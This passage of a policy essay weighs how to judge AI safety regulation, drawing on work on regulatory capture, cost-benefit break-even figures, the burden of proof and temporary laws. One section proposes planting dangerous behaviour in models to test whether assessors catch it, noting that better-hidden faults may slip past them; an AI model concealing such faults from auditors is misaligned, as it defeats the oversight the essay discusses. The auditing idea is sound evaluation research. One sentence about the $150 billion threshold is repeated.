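The tests depend on knowing what the public interest is, but the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. The experts disagreed less than that number suggests. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and beneficial use in seven, while no other goal came up in more than four. The interviewers asked the experts to name goals, not rank them, so someone who mentioned only transparency may well have cared about innovation too.

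A legislator can therefore safely assume that preventing mass death is in the public interest, but she can't learn from the interviews how much competition to give up to prevent it. Wei and colleagues note that scholars consider both catastrophic accidents and monopolies to be against the public interest, and a single rule might prevent accidents while encouraging monopolies.

The law professor James Kwak describes a similar difficulty with banks in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under this rule, Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, fifteen supported the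 bank, and the Supreme Court ruled for the bank.

Kwak points out that someone could honestly believe that freeing banks from fifty sets of rules would make credit cheaper, even though the regulator seems to have been working for Citibank. Supporters of a single federal AI law make much the same argument about state AI laws. Kwak concludes that it is hard to prove that most financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis was clearly against the public interest, given what people knew at the time.

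People can still judge a rule without agreeing on everything, as long as they state their values first. Suppose two legislators agree that a bill would cut the probability of catastrophe by 5 in 100,000, which is worth $170 billion at the earlier stakes. They also agree that compliance would cost $20 billion. One values the lost competition at $50 billion and votes for the bill, while the other values it at $300 billion and votes against it. Each can see exactly why the other disagrees. The bill is worth passing only if the lost competition is worth less than $150 billion, so a convincing estimate above that should turn the first legislator against the bill, and one below it should win over the second.

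A convincing estimate of the loss should turn the first legislator against the bill if it is above $150 billion, and win over the second if it is below.

This works when they disagree about facts. But if one of them cares more about independent startups than the other does, stating their values reveals the disagreement, and settling it takes a vote.

### The world without the rule

Nobody can observe the same country with and without a law at the same time. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* explains that anyone can observe lobbying, but showing that it had influence means estimating what regulators would have done without it. Measuring a safety rule's effect on a danger likewise means estimating how great the danger would have been without the rule.

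Judging whether a rule works is especially hard when the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has never happened. Suppose a working rule would cut the chance of catastrophe over ten years from 5 percent to 4 percent. A safe decade would then be 96 percent likely if the rule works and 95 percent likely if it doesn't, so it is almost no evidence that the rule works. Someone who began 50 percent sure that it did should be 50.3 percent sure after ten safe years.

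A disaster wouldn't settle the question either. Kwak notes that bad luck can give a good policy a bad outcome, so the financial crisis doesn't strictly prove that deregulation was a mistake, though he strongly doubts the crisis was a fluke. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, finds capture easier to diagnose in BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the government plainly failed to protect the public and the companies had considerable influence over the agency, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to make the diagnosis.

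Supporters can reply that the steps by which a rule works can be observed even if its final result can't. Researchers could plant dangerous behavior in 20 models and count how many the assessors catch. Officials could record how often developers delay a model after a bad report, and whether the repairs work when someone repeats the test.

Planting faults for assessors to find is a better way to show that a rule fails than to show that it works. If assessors catch none of the planted faults, the rule probably isn't working. If they catch 15, they may still miss a real fault that is better hidden, and the probability that such a fault would lead to extinction remains a guess.

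### When a safer rule excludes most entrants

Suppose a rule requires every frontier developer to protect its models against theft by foreign governments, which costs $2 billion. Three incumbents can afford this, but nine of the ten companies that would otherwise have reached the frontier within five years give up. The rule cuts the probability of catastrophe by 10 in 100,000, a reduction worth $340 billion, and costs $150 billion, mostly in lost competition.

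The rule is worth adopting according to the break-even calculation. But leaving the technology to so few companies might raise the chance that one of them gains uncontrollable power. If this risk adds 2 in 100,000 to the probability of catastrophe, the rule still has a net benefit of $122 billion, but if it adds 12 in 100,000, the rule has a net loss of $218 billion. No one can estimate the danger of concentrated power precisely enough to choose between these answers.

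A fixed ranking of the tests wouldn't help. If safety always came first, legislators would have to accept a rule that cut the risk by one in a billion, even if it left only one developer in the world. If competition always came first, they would have to reject a rule that prevented a nearly certain disaster if it also kept out most new companies.

Redesigning the rule is often the best response. The government could build a secure computing center and rent space to entrants, which would give much of the same protection without requiring each company to spend $2 billion. Much of the exclusion under the meat, toy and tobacco laws also came from details that Congress could have changed.

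Legislators can also discard any option that is worse than another on both counts. Suppose one rule cuts the probability by 20 in 100,000 and excludes nine entrants, another cuts it by 18 and excludes three, and a third cuts it by 10 and excludes four. Legislators can discard the third, because the second is safer and excludes fewer entrants. They can't use this method to choose between the first two, because the first is safer but excludes more entrants.

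A rule can't be redesigned to stop excluding companies when the exclusion itself provides the protection. A ban on releasing very dangerous open-weight models keeps out companies whose business is to release such models, and no shared facility would change that. Someone then has to decide whether releasing the models is more dangerous than shutting those companies out.

### Judges who share the industry's outlook

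Few people outside the industry understand frontier models well, so the officials who judge AI rules need the industry's help. These officials may come to see the world as the companies do without taking a bribe or hoping for a job. Kwak calls this cultural capture and says it can happen because regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circles.

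Two experiments he cites support the psychology. In one, trainees in a Swiss military program trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the platoons had been formed at random. In the other, people offered more money to players who had a "star", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz, although the stars were given out almost at random.

The evidence from actual regulators is thinner. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new federal consumer agency. An executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the agency's staff. The man, who worked for a bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak also cites a regulator's estimate that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of 475 meetings about new financial rules. These facts show that regulators and the industry were close, but not that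 this closeness changed a decision.

In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak wrote that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ordinary ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that cultural capture is difficult to prove. But he argues against ignoring it, because a government that guards only against bribery leaves every other kind of influence unchecked.

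American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner explains how companies with enough money can send a constant stream of letters, technical comments and petitions. Overworked officials struggle to keep up, public interest groups run out of time and money, and the companies that remain can then dominate the result. Wagner says this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody means to overwhelm them. Unintended dominance would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires intent, but the public would be no better off.

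So far, secrecy seems to be a bigger problem for officials dealing with AI than too much technical detail. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, people mentioned companies managing what information officials received, usually by withholding it, while overload came up in only one. The 40 federal requests that Tran and colleagues studied drew 13,698 comments, but the researchers excluded 10,452 of them for being under two pages long, and most of those came from individuals.

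In seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews, people mentioned the influence of status, including politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". No one suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak says bank regulators did with theirs. But the interviews took place in early 2024, when there were hardly any AI regulators. An agency that hires from the leading developers could soon look more like the bank regulators Kwak describes. An agency full of safety researchers might instead be too quick to believe a warning, just as critics sometimes accuse the Environmental Protection Agency of capture by environmental groups.

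Wagner suggests several remedies. Courts could trust a rule more when groups on all sides took an active part in making it. Panels of scientists and citizens could broaden an agency's perspective, and large companies could compete to expose the weaknesses in each other's proposals. An AI agency could also pay someone to argue against its preferred rule.

These remedies would help with one-sided advice, but everyone might still depend on the same company's data. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, procedures meant to discourage capture can also make it worse. In Wagner's history, for example, reforms in the 1970s that opened agencies to the public also helped to overwhelm them with paper. Giving officials the power to inspect models themselves would do more good than another round of comments.

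### Claims that no evidence could refute

Supporters of a safety rule can defend it against any evidence by saying the stakes justify it. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, they can say the rule worked. If there is an accident, they can say the rule should have been stricter. If compliance costs ten times as much as expected, they can say the cost is still negligible compared with extinction.

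Opponents can accuse any rule of being regulatory capture. If the largest AI companies support it, opponents can say the companies wrote it, and if the companies oppose it, that they are pretending. Opponents can say that a strict rule keeps out competitors and that a weak one shows the companies got their way. Any of these claims may be true of a particular bill, but someone ready to use all of them is no longer examining the bill itself.

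In his review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Philip Wallach describes how people use scholarship on capture as a weapon in political arguments. Christine Todd Whitman, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, complained in her endorsement of the book that people use the term "capture" to question a regulation without trying to understand the science behind it. ProMarket points out that the existence of capture doesn't mean every rule is captured.

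Both sides can make their claims testable by saying what would change their minds:

| Claim | Evidence that should count against it |
|---|---|
| The rule makes a catastrophe less likely | Assessors miss most planted faults, or developers ignore bad reports |
| Only a rule this strict will work | A lighter rule elsewhere catches the same faults and leads to the same repairs |
| The rule keeps competitors out | New companies keep reaching the frontier and say compliance was a minor cost |
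| Incumbents shaped the rule to exclude rivals | Drafts show that the exclusive clause came from someone else, and that incumbents tried to remove it |
| The rule protects nobody | Tests reveal dangers that developers had missed and then repair |

It is best for both sides to agree on the numbers before they see the results. Supporters could promise to back repealing the rules if assessors find fewer than half of the planted faults within two years. Opponents could promise to stop saying the rules shut out competitors if at least three new companies reach the frontier within five years. Some people will break these promises, but the public will at least know they made them.

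Some claims remain untestable. No result could directly confirm that a rule had prevented extinction, so supporters should treat that claim as a judgment and not ask critics to disprove it.

### Who has to prove the case

When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, legislators still have to vote, and the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. Carvão and colleagues describe two opposing traditions. People who favor leaving AI unregulated point to the 1990s, when the government shielded the internet from regulation and online commerce flourished. People who favor precaution blame poor mental health and damage to democracy on the lack of rules for social media. Neither example is a good guide to the risk of extinction, because a society can survive bad internet policy and change it later.

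The precautionary position puts the burden of proof on those who oppose protection. Governments adopted a moderate version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Supporters of applying this to AI argue that waiting for proof could mean acting only after a catastrophe. Developers also know the most about their own models, so if the public has to prove the danger, a company benefits from keeping quiet about it.

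The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution can forbid every option, because regulation creates risks too. Delaying AI might delay medical cures, and restricting it might concentrate power. This objection is stronger against rules that could increase the risk they are meant to reduce. Suppose a rule costs $40 billion and has an even chance of providing $340 billion of protection. If it has no effect when it fails, adopting it by mistake wastes $40 billion, while rejecting it by mistake forgoes a net gain of $300 billion. But if it could instead raise the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it, adopting it by mistake could cost $380 billion, and precaution no longer favors the rule.

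A presumption against regulation puts the burden of proof on a rule's supporters. This protects companies that don't exist yet and so can't testify against a bill. It also guards against rules that are hard to remove once incumbents have learned to profit from them. Its weakness is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, change is expensive. With AI, the information could arrive too late to be useful.

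Temporary rules are a compromise that lets legislators act before they have proof but requires someone to produce evidence to keep the rule in force. If a mistaken rule costs $4 billion a year, it wastes $12 billion if it ends after three years, compared with $40 billion over ten. However, some of the harm may outlast the rule, because startups that closed while it was in force won't reopen when it ends.

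Renewal also reopens the question of who bears the burden of proof. In 1994 Congress banned many semiautomatic assault weapons for ten years. Shortly before the ban expired, the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded in a study for the Justice Department that renewing it might affect gun violence too little to measure reliably. The law had exempted large numbers of existing weapons and magazines, which delayed any effect. When Congress let the ban expire, no one was sure whether it had failed or needed more time. Evidence about a rule against AI catastrophes would be even weaker, because no one can count catastrophes that didn't happen.

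A temporary AI law should therefore specify what evidence will count, fund its collection from the first day, and specify for each clause what happens if the evidence is unclear. A duty to test or report could continue unless opponents showed that it was useless or harmful, because its likely worst result is wasted money. A licensing requirement or a ban on new models can destroy competitors and concentrate power, so it could lapse unless supporters showed that it was still necessary. If letting a ban lapse would allow something irreversible, such as the release of a model that can help build biological weapons, the developer should first have to show that the release is safe.
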